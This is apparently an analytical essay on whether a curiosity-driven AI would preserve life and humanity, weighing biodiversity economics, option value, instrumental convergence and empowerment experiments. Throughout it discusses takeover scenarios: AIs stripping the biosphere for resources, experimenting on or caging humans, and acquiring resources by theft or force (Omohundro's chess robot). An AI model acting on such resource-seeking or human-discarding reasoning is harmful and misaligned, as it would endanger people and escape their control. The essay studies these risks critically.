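Suppose there are 10 million species and a cure is worth a billion dollars. If each species has a one-in-a-billion chance of having the cure, an extra species is worth about a dollar, because it almost certainly lacks the cure. If the chance is one in a million, the extra species is worth less than 5 cents, because some other species almost certainly has the cure. Whatever the chance, the extra species is worth at most about 37 dollars. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* describes the dilemma in similar terms, but adds that drugs may not be the most important reason to preserve variety. *Investments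 in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* infers that the value per hectare is also low, because clearing a little more land usually eliminates few species.

Species can be worth a lot in total even when one more would add almost nothing. Simpson and Sedjo, in *Valuing Biodiversity*, compare natural assets to water, which is essential in total but cheap by the litre because it is plentiful. In the example with one species in a million, the 10 million species together are worth nearly the full billion dollars before testing costs. If nine tenths of them disappeared, the rest would still be worth about 630 million dollars, but an extra species would be worth 368 dollars instead of 5 cents. A learner that valued species this way would give them up readily at first and more reluctantly as fewer remained. It would stop when the next species was worth more than any other use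 of the land.

Redundancy would reduce the value of an extra species more slowly for an information-gain agent than for a drug company, which has no use for a second source of the same cure. Coffee and tea both contain caffeine, for example, but an agent that has studied the coffee plant can still learn something from the tea plant. Related species share so much, though, that redundancy would still reduce the value of an extra one to the agent.

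Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, object that researchers don't search in random order. They know, for instance, that plants in deserts, rainforests and coral reefs have especially elaborate chemical defences. One company found an anti-coagulant good enough for human trials after screening venom from only seventy snake species. When researchers can use scientific knowledge to identify promising species, a company will pay for access to them because this saves it the cost of searching elsewhere.

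Suppose ordinary species each have a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular cure and cost 100 dollars to test. Finding the cure takes a million tests on average, which cost 100 million dollars. Testing a species with a one-in-a-hundred chance first saves about 1 per cent of that on average, so that species is worth about a million dollars. Doubling the value of the cure does not change this figure. Rausser and Small derive the same result in general, and their simulations suggest that some habitats could be valuable enough to pay for their own conservation.

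Their model also implies that cheaper testing makes promising species less valuable. If a test costs 1 dollar instead of 100, the species in the example is worth only about 10,000 dollars. A very capable AI might test so cheaply that it would lose little by not preserving the most promising habitats. Its prior knowledge would help it choose what to study first, but it would depend less on any one choice.

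### Records, samples, reserves and simulations

Even if an agent still wants the information in a species, it may not need the living species. The $2 \times 10^{16}$ bits in one copy of each invented genome would fill 2.5 million gigabytes, which a single data centre could store. However, this record would leave out most of what the organisms do. Recorders also have to decide in advance what to write down. A century-old catalogue of bird plumage, for example, cannot be used to find out what was in the birds' blood.

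With frozen samples, researchers can answer more questions later, because they can thaw one and measure something nobody had thought of when it was frozen. In principle, an agent could also regrow the organism. Landenmark and colleagues mention attempts to bring back the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, and say such efforts are still at an early stage. But a frozen cell does not contain what an animal learns from others. A young whooping crane follows older cranes on its first migration, and one grown from frozen cells after the species had died out would have none to follow.

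A small reserve keeps living animals and many of their relationships. By a common rule of thumb in ecology, the number of species grows as the fourth root of the area, so a tenth of the land could support 56 per cent of the species and a hundredth could support 32 per cent. That makes a small reserve attractive to an agent that wants the rest of the land for something else, but it works badly for animals like the Siberian crane, which migrates more than 5,000 miles.

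Small reserves are also fragile. Bennett imagines a sealed aquarium in which the fish eat all the plants and then starve. In a larger aquarium, this is less likely to happen everywhere at once. An agent that keeps only the species it finds interesting runs a similar risk, since an interesting orchid may depend on a bee that the agent finds dull. In *Conservation priorities when species interact*, Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014) add such dependencies to the Noah's Ark problem and develop a new way to rank conservation projects. These dependencies also make a learner's choice harder, because it has to understand an ecosystem fairly well before it knows which parts it can do without.

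A simulation could preserve ecological relationships and whole landscapes, and the agent could run it repeatedly. But as with any program it writes for itself, the agent could learn only what follows from the rules. How much that is worth depends on what the agent wants to know. Bennett's 2012 essay describes an imaginary Earth where a fixed rule replaces every chance event in its history. Life there would be about as deep as real life, but with different accidents. An agent might learn more about how biospheres work in general from a thousand such worlds than from one real Earth, but to learn what actually happened on this one, it would need the original or very good records of it.

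There is also no quick way to get a realistic biosphere out of simple rules. Bennett proves that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so the simulation would have to run something like the long computation that evolution performed. An agent could start from records of existing organisms instead, but any gaps in the records would carry over into the simulation. To find the mistakes, the agent would have to compare simulated wolves with real ones, which gives it a reason to keep some real wolves until it trusts the simulation.

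### Selective preservation

People also keep only part of nature, and they choose it by their own criteria. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) describes research by Weitzman and the economist Andrew Metrick on which endangered species attract attention and money. Large, furry or feathered species attract more of both than species like the sand skink, a small Florida lizard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be disastrous for humanity, cite this selectiveness to argue against the hope that AIs will conserve humans as humans conserve nature. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they say an AI is unlikely to acquire a drive to conserve at all. If it did, they expect the drive to be mixed with the AI's other values, as it is in people. People campaign for pandas and neglect the giant earwig, and many would gladly see malaria-carrying mosquitoes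 disappear. People might also alter what they kept, for example by changing parasitic wasps so that they no longer ate their hosts alive. An AI might similarly keep humans but remove loneliness or music.

Human conservation is only a loose comparison, because nobody knows what else an AI would value. A purely curious agent would value nothing else, so it would choose differently from people. It would keep the earwig over the panda if it understood the earwig less well, and it would have no objection to the wasps. It would leave out what was redundant. Eight billion people share nearly all their genes and much of their culture, so after the first few million, one more person might add very little to what it could learn.

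## The argument that a curious AI would protect life

People who hope a curious AI would protect life expect it to preserve more than a selection of the least redundant species, but they disagree about how much more.

### Three versions of the argument

Schmidhuber offers the weakest assurance that curious AIs would protect life. In a 2017 essay for Scientific American, he predicted that only some AIs would stay fascinated with life, and that humans would play no significant part in the spread of intelligence through space. He added on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, and will then find that other AIs are their best sources of information. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he gave a different reason for reassurance, which is that most beings are interested mainly in their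 own kind. Humans take little interest in ants, but they don't kill them all just because humans are smarter. He expects AIs to treat humans the same way, so he thinks their lack of interest will keep life safe once their curiosity no longer protects it.

In 2023 remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Musk argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity for the same reason that it would find Earth far more interesting than Mars. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. By his February 2026 interview with Patel, he had tied the idea to xAI's mission of understanding the universe. He argued that understanding requires minds, so an AI with that mission would want more intelligence to exist, and more kinds of it. It would also want to see what becomes of humanity.

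When Patel asked why the AI wouldn't prefer robots, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only slightly more robots, all of them identical, while the AI would lose the information that humanity holds and any chance to see how humanity develops. He called all this a matter of probabilities. He does not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, so he thinks a lot depends on what the AI considers worth keeping.

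*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broadest claim, that almost any superintelligence would leave humanity undisturbed, whatever its final goal. Its author called the argument speculative and asked for criticism. The post reasons that an agent with any goal does better if it understands the world, which means finding patterns that describe the world briefly. To find new patterns, the agent needs something complex to study. A simulation wouldn't provide them, because it only works out the consequences of patterns the agent already has. Complexity that nobody has simulated is scarce, since the universe is mostly empty space, and human civilisation is the largest known source of it. Interfering with civilisation would spoil the data. A superintelligence would therefore secure its own survival, quietly leave Earth, and keep part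 of itself there to observe.

### What the argument needs

All three versions draw on some or all of the following premises:

- Life, including humanity, is the richest thing to learn from that the AI knows of.
- The AI cannot make anything that would teach it as much for less.
- Studying life leaves it intact.
- The AI's interest in life lasts.

Schmidhuber rejects the idea that an AI's interest in life would last. Musk's argument depends on every premise, because he hopes that humanity will keep growing. Only the LessWrong post gives reasons why an AI could not replace life with something artificial and why it would study life without interfering with it.

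If all of this were true, a curious AI would keep life. It would still not follow that people would live well.

### Life compared with rocks

Life is arguably the richest source of new patterns within easy reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, describe living systems as an almost endless source of regularities, in which each discovery exposes more puzzles. But they say the same of weather and climate, and a planet can have weather without life. Their two artificial examples are the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that a one-line formula generates, and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.

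Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that how interesting an object is depends on the learner as well as the object, so an AI may not find the same things interesting as people do. Even if life is more complex than anything else the AI could study, its most complex parts may not be the ones people care about. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few facts about taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everybody nutrient sludge.

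### Life compared with everything the AI could build

Mars is a poor standard of comparison because a capable AI could rearrange the matter of either planet, so it would not have to choose between Earth as it is and a field of rocks. Patel raised this objection with Musk, saying that humans are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Musk compared humanity only with trivial alternatives, never with the most interesting possible ones. He asked why the AI wouldn't make robots different from one another if the trouble with them is that they are all the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that even an AI that found humans interesting would have far more interesting uses for their matter and energy, such as building other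 minds to study.

Musk's point about the tiny increase in the number of robots is better than his comparison with rocks. It is about what the AI would gain from the last small share of its resources, and it works if the robots duplicate one another. Suppose an AI has room for 1,000 projects, one of which is humanity. If the robot projects are all alike, and the tenth teaches a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on, then the AI gains by keeping humanity if humanity teaches more than a thousandth as much as the first robot project. If every robot project can be new and teach as much as the first, humanity has to teach more than the first. The dispute is therefore about how long an AI could keep inventing things that differ from one another as much as humans differ from robots.

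Patel suggested a compromise in which the AI makes a million varieties of robot, sends them to other stars and leaves the humans on Earth. That is quite possible as long as other stars are easy to reach and Earth's matter has no special use. But an AI that wanted only to learn would have no reason to leave Earth alone if it thought it could learn more by using the planet some other way.

A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar objection, asking how likely it is that a flourishing society of happy humans is the best arrangement of molecules a superhuman intellect could devise for producing interesting surprises. The commenter suggested that a genetically engineered species or a carefully designed chaotic machine might do better. The reply was that anything the AI had shaped would be contaminated, much as a language model learns less from text that another language model wrote.

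This reply is partly right. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also warn that artificial data may lack the depth of natural things, so that a learner makes some quick progress and then no more. But a new species with an AI-designed genome, living in a real pond rather than a simulation, would mutate, compete and die in ways that its designer hadn't worked out. It would therefore supply the kind of complexity that the LessWrong post calls scarce. To remedy shallow data, Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose working out how to build artificial environments with structure at every scale, which they consider an unsolved problem. If people or AIs solved it, life would lose much of its advantage.

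### Tegmark's argument

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark extends the comparison to every possible arrangement of matter. He first asks which goals would still make sense to an AI as its understanding grew. An AI with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven might begin by encouraging people to go to church, but the goal would become meaningless if the AI discovered that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to words such as "interesting" and "beautiful", which trace back to human evolution and may have no rigorous definition. The only goals he trusts to stay well defined are based on physical quantities, such as the computing capacity of the universe or the AI's own ability to predict the future.

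He adds that humans are a historical accident and do not seem to be the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. An AI with a rigorously defined goal could therefore better achieve that goal by eliminating them.

A designer who wants a curious AI can therefore either keep the everyday human sense of "interesting" or replace the word with a formula, such as information gain. If the designer keeps the everyday sense, the AI may one day find that the word has no clear meaning. A formula avoids this problem but doesn't single out humans.

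Tegmark's reasons don't fully support his conclusion. Something can belong to the best collection without being among the best individual items. For example, the best possible library of a thousand books would leave out some of the thousand best books to make room for subjects such as plumbing. An AI that rewarded itself for variety might keep humans for the same reason. Tegmark's list of definable goals also includes maximising the share of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans, and humans would obviously be the best solution to that problem. His argument therefore applies to goals that don't mention humans. It shows that human survival would be a coincidence under those goals, but not that it would be impossible. The claim that humans are more interesting than rocks isn't a reason to expect that coincidence, so anyone who relies on curiosity to protect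 people needs a different one.

### The hidden-seed device

In his objection to Schmidhuber, Yudkowsky names a specific thing that an AI could build instead of keeping life. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science, music and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). He had set out the theory in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). An AI that sought compression progress might see humans as natural allies because they produce art and science.

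Yudkowsky replied in the question session that an AI that wanted only to find simple explanations for what it saw could build huge numbers of devices that compute complicated output from a hidden seed and then reveal the seed. He and Soares recall the exchange in *Taking the AI's Perspective*.

Take a device that outputs a million binary digits from a 100-bit seed. The AI has to build it without knowing the seed, for example by having a sealed mechanism toss 100 coins. Before the device reveals the seed, the AI can find no pattern in the digits and needs about 1,000,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it needs only the seed and the rule, and it has to store the rule only once for all such devices. Its compression progress is therefore

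$$1{,}000{,}000 - 100 = 999{,}900 \text{ bits}$$

and it can toss the coins again and repeat the process indefinitely. A computer that ran through a million seeds a second would need less than six hours to earn $2 \times 10^{16}$ bits of compression progress, as many bits as one copy of every genome in the invented biosphere contains. Yudkowsky and Soares put the advantage over keeping humans around and talking to them at thousands or millions of times more simple explanations per second.

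An agent that seeks information gain would learn far less from the device. It can expect to gain at most 100 bits, the length of the seed, and it gains nothing from a new seed if its hypotheses are only about how such devices work in general.

Information gain doesn't completely remove the problem, though. If the agent's hypotheses cover the contents of every device, the agent can gain more information by making the seeds longer. Opening a sealed box of a million random bits would then give it a million bits of information without any computation. To rule this out, the designer would have to specify which facts count as worth learning.

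In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Moshe Looks, then at Google, credits the objection to Steve Rayhawk and shows that whether it applies to compression progress depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, discovering the seed brings no compression progress. The agent can already store a short stretch of the output with a program that tries every possible seed until one fits, and this description is about as short as the seed itself.

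Suppose instead that the agent adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description. In the example, a description without the seed consists of about 100 digits of output plus a search through $2^{100}$ seeds. At about 100 steps per seed, the search adds roughly 107 bits, for a total of 207. With the seed, the description is 100 bits long and the time to print a million digits adds about 20, for a total of 120. Revealing the seed is then worth about 87 bits, which is close to the information gain.

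But Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent cannot search through $2^{100}$ seeds, so it needs a million bits of storage until the device reveals the seed, and then it collects the full reward. The objection therefore applies fully to any agent that could be built.

Looks proposes that designers weight compression progress by its subject, giving zero weight to sequences like these and positive weight to things like books and human faces. That might work, but the protection would then come from the weights, because a designer who specifies that faces matter and hidden seeds don't has given the AI a goal besides curiosity.

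### Whether study would leave life alone

According to the LessWrong post, a superintelligence would keep its distance because interference spoils data. As evidence, the post cites the growth of the environmental movement, the protection of islanders in the Nicobar archipelago from outside contact, and the sterilisation of Mars probes. The Mars probes fit the argument well, since microbes from Earth could ruin a search for life there. The islanders are a poor example because people who want to protect them mostly do so for moral reasons, namely that contact could kill them or that they have a right to be left alone. A purely curious AI would not share those reasons. Musk's remark to Patel that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees has the same weakness.

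Some questions, such as how a language changes over centuries, can only be answered by leaving the subject undisturbed. Others are easier to answer by intervening, and Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. He suggests that a curious AI might dissect a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, or make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer, as a control group. An AI with both kinds of question would have a reason to leave some people alone and experiment on others, so its need for undisturbed subjects would protect at most part of humanity.

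Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI could also make the universe easier to understand by simplifying it. How serious these concerns are depends on the AI's objective. An AI whose objective is certainty about the future could achieve it by killing everyone, but one that seeks information gain would have less reason to, since killing people would tell it little about what they would have done.

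### How long the interest would last

Like Schmidhuber, Alexander expects the AI's interest to fade. He compares it to scientists' interest in laboratory rats. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. He suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might become interested in intelligent lizard-people instead.

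The best reply is that life is too deep for any learner to finish. A learner doesn't know in advance how deep a subject is, however, and has to judge from its own progress when to stop. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied this problem mathematically. They represent each object of study as a string of binary digits, and each discovery as a drop in the length of the shortest description that the learner has found. Let $g$ be how much further the learner has searched since its last discovery, measured in bits of program complexity. If the strings come from random typing, the learner should expect to find about

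$$g \times 2^{-(g-1)}$$

bits of further structure. At $g = 3$, that is 0.75 bits. At $g = 10$ it is about 0.02, and at $g = 20$ about 0.00004. Under a different prior, which favours objects that a computer can produce quickly, the learner should expect no further discovery at all.

These results concern an idealised search in which each extra bit can stand for more computing time than any real machine could supply, so they describe a tendency and can't be used to predict when an AI would give up on biology. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect structured natural objects to behave better than random strings, since a long, steady run of discoveries rarely stops abruptly. But an AI that used such a rule would judge life by how much it had recently learned from it. After long enough without a discovery, it would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that there was nothing more to learn.

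For that stage, Schmidhuber relies on the AIs' indifference. He thinks bored AIs will leave for space and have no more reason to wipe out humans than humans have to wipe out ants. But ants survive because they are numerous, hardy and small, and because people have no use for most of the matter in them. Builders still pour concrete without checking the site for ants' nests. In his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber predicts that the AIs' self-replicating factories will transform the solar system before moving on to the rest of the galaxy, but he gives no reason why they would avoid Earth.

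### Interest is not welfare

Alexander's remark about fruit flies applies even if an AI never loses interest. Geneticists have kept fruit flies for more than a century, feeding them and protecting them from predators, but also irradiating them and breeding them with legs where their antennae should be. Interest makes the scientist want the fly to exist and be available, but not necessarily to fare well. Similarly, an AI could find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or keep people in tanks and poke at them.

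People would be no better off if they were the most interesting thing an AI could find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that outcome to be horrible, and Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy being optimised to interest an AI as much as possible. A comfortable, settled life is often predictable, so an AI that valued surprise would have a reason to disrupt it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might keep humans only as a historical record, with their brains preserved in amber or their atoms described in a file.

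The LessWrong post offers a partial answer, since an AI that never interferes would not put anyone in a tank. But it would not stop a famine or a plague either. People would be roughly as well off as they would have been without it, which is better than most of the alternatives here but well short of the future Musk hopes for.

When Patel asked whether a chimpanzee reserve was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. An AI that cared about expanding human civilisation for its own sake might well protect people, but it would then have a goal besides curiosity.

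### The value of waiting

An AI that doesn't yet know what it could learn from life has a reason to delay destroying it, and most of the objections above don't defeat this reason. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, in work on preserving the environment. If a step is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has value, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

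Suppose an AI can convert the biosphere into computers and instruments, which would yield 12 units of whatever it values. There is one chance in four that the biosphere, left alone, would yield 40, and otherwise it would yield nothing. A study that costs 1 unit would settle which is the case. After the study, the AI can keep the biosphere if it turns out to be rich and convert it if not. The expected value of studying first is

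$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 40 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 12 = 18$$

compared with 12 for converting at once and 10 for leaving the biosphere alone without a study. An AI that could not study first would therefore convert. The option of waiting changes its decision, because a converted biosphere can't be turned back.

The argument doesn't require the AI to care about life, or to think that life is probably valuable. Let $p$ be the chance that the biosphere is rich, $K$ what a rich one yields, $C$ the yield from conversion and $c$ the cost of the study. Studying first is the better plan when

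$$p\,(K - C) > c$$

With the other numbers unchanged, any chance above about 3.6 per cent is enough to justify the study. A more impatient AI would need a higher chance. If the study delays everything after it by one step, an AI with a discount factor below about 0.68 should convert at once.

The value of waiting also depends on what else the AI could build with the same matter. If conversion yielded more than 36 units instead of 12, the study would no longer be worthwhile. An AI therefore has less reason to wait as it gets better at building interesting things.

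The LessWrong post gives a version of this argument for an AI that isn't curious. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might one day meet a rival that wants to fill it with screwdrivers, and something in human civilisation might help the paperclip-maker win. Suppose the paperclip-maker expects to reach a billion stars like the Sun. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so by sparing Earth the AI would give up about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ of its total material. If the rest were at stake in the contest, even a tiny improvement in its chance of winning would outweigh that loss.

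That argument is stronger than it may seem, but it omits several considerations. Records or samples might give the AI most of the benefit of protecting life. Nearby matter is also worth more to an AI that is just starting to expand than its share of the total would suggest. The post also ranks survival above complexity and assumes that humans are no threat. But people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be the rival that the first one fears.

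Waiting also protects life only until the results come in. In the example, the study finds nothing in three cases out of four, and the AI then converts the biosphere. If it can try again, it may wait a little longer. Suppose each further study reduces the AI's total by 1 unit and is half as likely as the last to reveal something worth 40. The AI would do only three studies, because a fourth would add less than 0.9 units on average. It would then convert the biosphere in about 62 per cent of cases instead of 75. Even in the remaining cases, a curious AI might gain its 40 units by learning everything it could from life, and then have no further reason to wait.

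## How the search for information changes the surroundings

The AI's study in the last example used 1 unit and left the biosphere unchanged, but real research usually changes its surroundings. An agent has to interfere with what it studies to answer some questions, and it needs matter and energy for its instruments whatever the question. Some objectives even reward an agent for rebuilding its surroundings when it has no question to answer.

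### Watching and intervening

Suppose an agent surveys a forest for beetles and a fungus and finds this:

| | Fungus | No fungus |
|---|---|---|
| **Beetles** | 40% of trees | 10% |
| **No beetles** | 10% | 40% |

The beetles may carry the fungus from tree to tree, or the fungus may soften the bark and let the beetles in. Both hypotheses fit the survey perfectly, and both predict that the next thousand trees will look the same, so surveying more trees gives the agent no information about which of the two causes the other.

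The agent can test the two hypotheses by putting beetles on randomly chosen young trees that neither beetles nor fungus have reached. If beetles carry the fungus, about 80 per cent of these trees will catch it. If the fungus comes first, the beetles will make no difference, and about 50 per cent will catch it, as in the forest as a whole. An agent that began undecided would expect to gain about 0.07 bits from the first tree. After 30 or 40 trees, it would typically have reached odds of around a thousand to one for the correct hypothesis.

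A third hypothesis, that damp soil encourages both beetles and fungus, could fit the same survey. The beetle experiment wouldn't distinguish this hypothesis from the one that the fungus comes first, because both predict 50 per cent. To distinguish them, the agent would also have to infect some trees with the fungus. So an agent that considers more explanations has a reason to interfere in more ways.

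The agent can sometimes learn enough by watching. It might see which organism arrives first on a tree, or a storm might kill the beetles in one valley and let the agent compare that valley with others. But the agent can't choose when a storm comes, and if it has a low discount factor, it would rather not wait.

Losing forty young trees does a forest little harm. Experiments do more damage when they test a limit, such as how much forest a region can lose before the rain fails, and the most damage when only one copy of the object exists. To find out by experiment how the climate would behave without forests, an agent would have to clear all of them, and it would have no second Earth for comparison. As with the four habitats, a patient agent would leave the clearance until last, and it might never need to do it if it had already learned the answer from small plots or models.

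To get undisturbed data, the agent would often have to protect only a small part of the forest, since a few dozen untouched trees are enough to compare with a few dozen treated ones. It would need a large reserve only if the effects of its experiments spread, as beetles do, or if it wanted to study something large, such as the migration of a herd.

An agent that records its own actions can correct its data for their effects, provided it understands those effects. Its experiments therefore spoil the most data at the start, when it understands least and has the most to learn from experimenting.

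### Matter and energy for research

Even an agent that only watched would need telescopes, sensors and computers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain *drives*, tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His list included drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into a general thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

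Omohundro's 2013 post on Self-Aware Systems describes a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to do so early, because it can then use the resources for longer and keep others from taking them first. If someone else already holds the resources, the robot may trade for them, steal them or kill to get them.

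The same post sets out a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should move resources between uses until an extra unit contributes equally in each. A curious agent would apply this to land too, keeping a hectare as forest only while it learned at least as much from the forest as it could by putting solar panels or laboratories there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the resource argument into a mathematical model. They mention AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. They also mention an AI that spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere as it tries to cure cancer.

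Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's state doesn't affect the total. In each region, the agent can take actions that use up or produce resources, and it can use what it gains in any region. A plan is a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make.

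Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, can extract more resources from it than it uses in doing so, and can use the gain to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. An agent that cares slightly about the region, so that the region's state can change its utility by at most $\Delta u$, still takes resources from it whenever the improvement elsewhere is greater than $\Delta u$.

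They illustrate the model with a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can permanently burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it still burns some bits there, turns others into 1s, and leaves at most one 0.

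A curious agent is not indifferent to the biosphere while it still has something to learn there. In the model's terms, $\Delta u$ is what the agent could still learn from the living biosphere, which shrinks as it learns. The model fits this case only approximately, because it scores final states, whereas a curious agent is rewarded along the way. What the agent learns in one region also affects what remains to learn in another.

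Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model has other limits. The agent always finds the best plan, it is not part of the world it acts on, and its actions in one region affect other regions only through its stock of resources. In reality, heat and smoke from a laboratory would drift into a nearby forest, so an agent could harm the forest even if it took nothing from it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the general thesis by using decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that rationality creates some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires. But by his reckoning, such an agent has at most an even chance of favouring choices that acquire resources. Critics reply that his models leave out actions that would put the agent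 in a better position later. The dispute matters less for a curious AI, because its desires would not be random. It wants to learn, and more instruments and computers help with nearly any kind of learning.

### Resources beyond the Earth

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent may find it easier to cool computers in space and to harvest sunlight in the asteroid belt, but they point out that it can take resources from both space and Earth. It would spare the biosphere only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, however much was available elsewhere.

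They doubt that living matter would be worth burning for fuel. By their figures, each square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds on the order of $10^8$ joules of chemical energy, so burning everything that grows there would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. In about 40 microseconds, the Sun gives off as much energy as all the living matter on land contains. An agent would therefore have little use for trees as fuel and would be more interested in the land they grow on.

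While the agent has few machines, abundance elsewhere gives the biosphere some protection, since a machine that is mining an asteroid is not clearing a forest. This protection weakens as the agent builds more machines and uses up the easier sources. It may also come too late, since the nearest matter is on Earth and people may hold much of it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades and cooperates with people only as long as it gains more that way than by force.

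The biosphere also depends on sunlight, and an agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would darken the Earth without touching it. The agent could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose almost no energy, but it would have no reason to if it had nothing left to learn from living things.

### Objectives that reward a remade world

An agent that wants to keep something may still want to change it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of chickens, which people keep because they have no more efficient way to make eggs. Farmers have bred hens to lay faster than they did a thousand years ago, and factory farms house them as cheaply as possible. An AI that kept humans for the truths they produce might similarly breed the most productive ones and house them using as few resources as it could. The comparison is weaker for questions that need undisturbed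 subjects, because caged hens still lay usable eggs, while observing caged people would be a poor way to learn about village life.

Other objectives reward a remade world directly. The clearest case is *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the *channel capacity* from the agent's actions to its later observations, which treats the world as a noisy telephone line from the agent to its own future senses:

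$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \big]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next action or sequence of actions and $S'$ is what it observes afterwards. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second how much of that variety is due to chance. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

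In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can step in four directions on an open grid has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it where it is, so it has three outcomes and about 1.58 bits. A television that shows static whatever the agent does gives it 0 bits, because its actions make no difference to what it sees. A television with 100 reliable channels and a remote control gives it about 6.6 bits.

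Salge and colleagues tested whether such an agent would rebuild its surroundings without being told to. They put one in a simulated world of blocks loosely modelled on the game Minecraft. At each turn, the agent could move, pick up or put down a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. Before each turn, it simulated every possible action, followed each with 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, and counted the different places where it could end up. It then chose the action with the highest count.

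In the first experiment, the world was three blocks by three and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. The team gave the agent one of three bodies and let it act for 1,000 turns:

| Body | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|
| Can climb one block | Dug down and used the blocks to build staircases |
| Can fly | Dug out the central column and destroyed the blocks, often leaving the corners |
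| Cannot climb | Stayed where it was and left the ground intact |

The agent that could not climb left its world intact because it could never have got out of a hole. It could still dig into intact ground, and its empowerment included the places it could reach that way, even though it never went there. For the flying agent, a block of earth was only an obstacle. The team also estimated how much empowerment each finished world would give the other agents. The climber's and flyer's worlds each suited the agent that had shaped them better than they suited the other.

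The second experiment added lava, which killed the agent if they were next to each other. A stream of lava cut the world in two, and the agent started in the smaller part. It usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. Salge and colleagues had given the agent no penalty for dying. It avoided the lava because a dead agent gets the same result whatever it tries, and a single possible outcome amounts to 0 bits. In the third experiment, lava spread across the whole surface. Some agents built a small island, some dug tunnels and sealed the entrance, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials.

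These results show that an agent can have a reason to dig up its surroundings even when it has no task and already knows exactly how its world works. But the worlds were tiny, and nothing in them was alive except the agent. The score counted only the agent's own position, so a block mattered only as a step or an obstacle. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it might build quite different things.

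A real biosphere would also contain other creatures, which an empowerment-seeker might not want around. Salge and colleagues note that unpredictable agents act as noise and lower the empowerment of an agent that interacts with them. The variety-seeking agent gained from opening the fence and letting its pet wander, but an empowerment-seeker might gain from keeping the fence shut. It would have a reason to protect living things that it could steer or that gave it more options, and to avoid or confine the rest.

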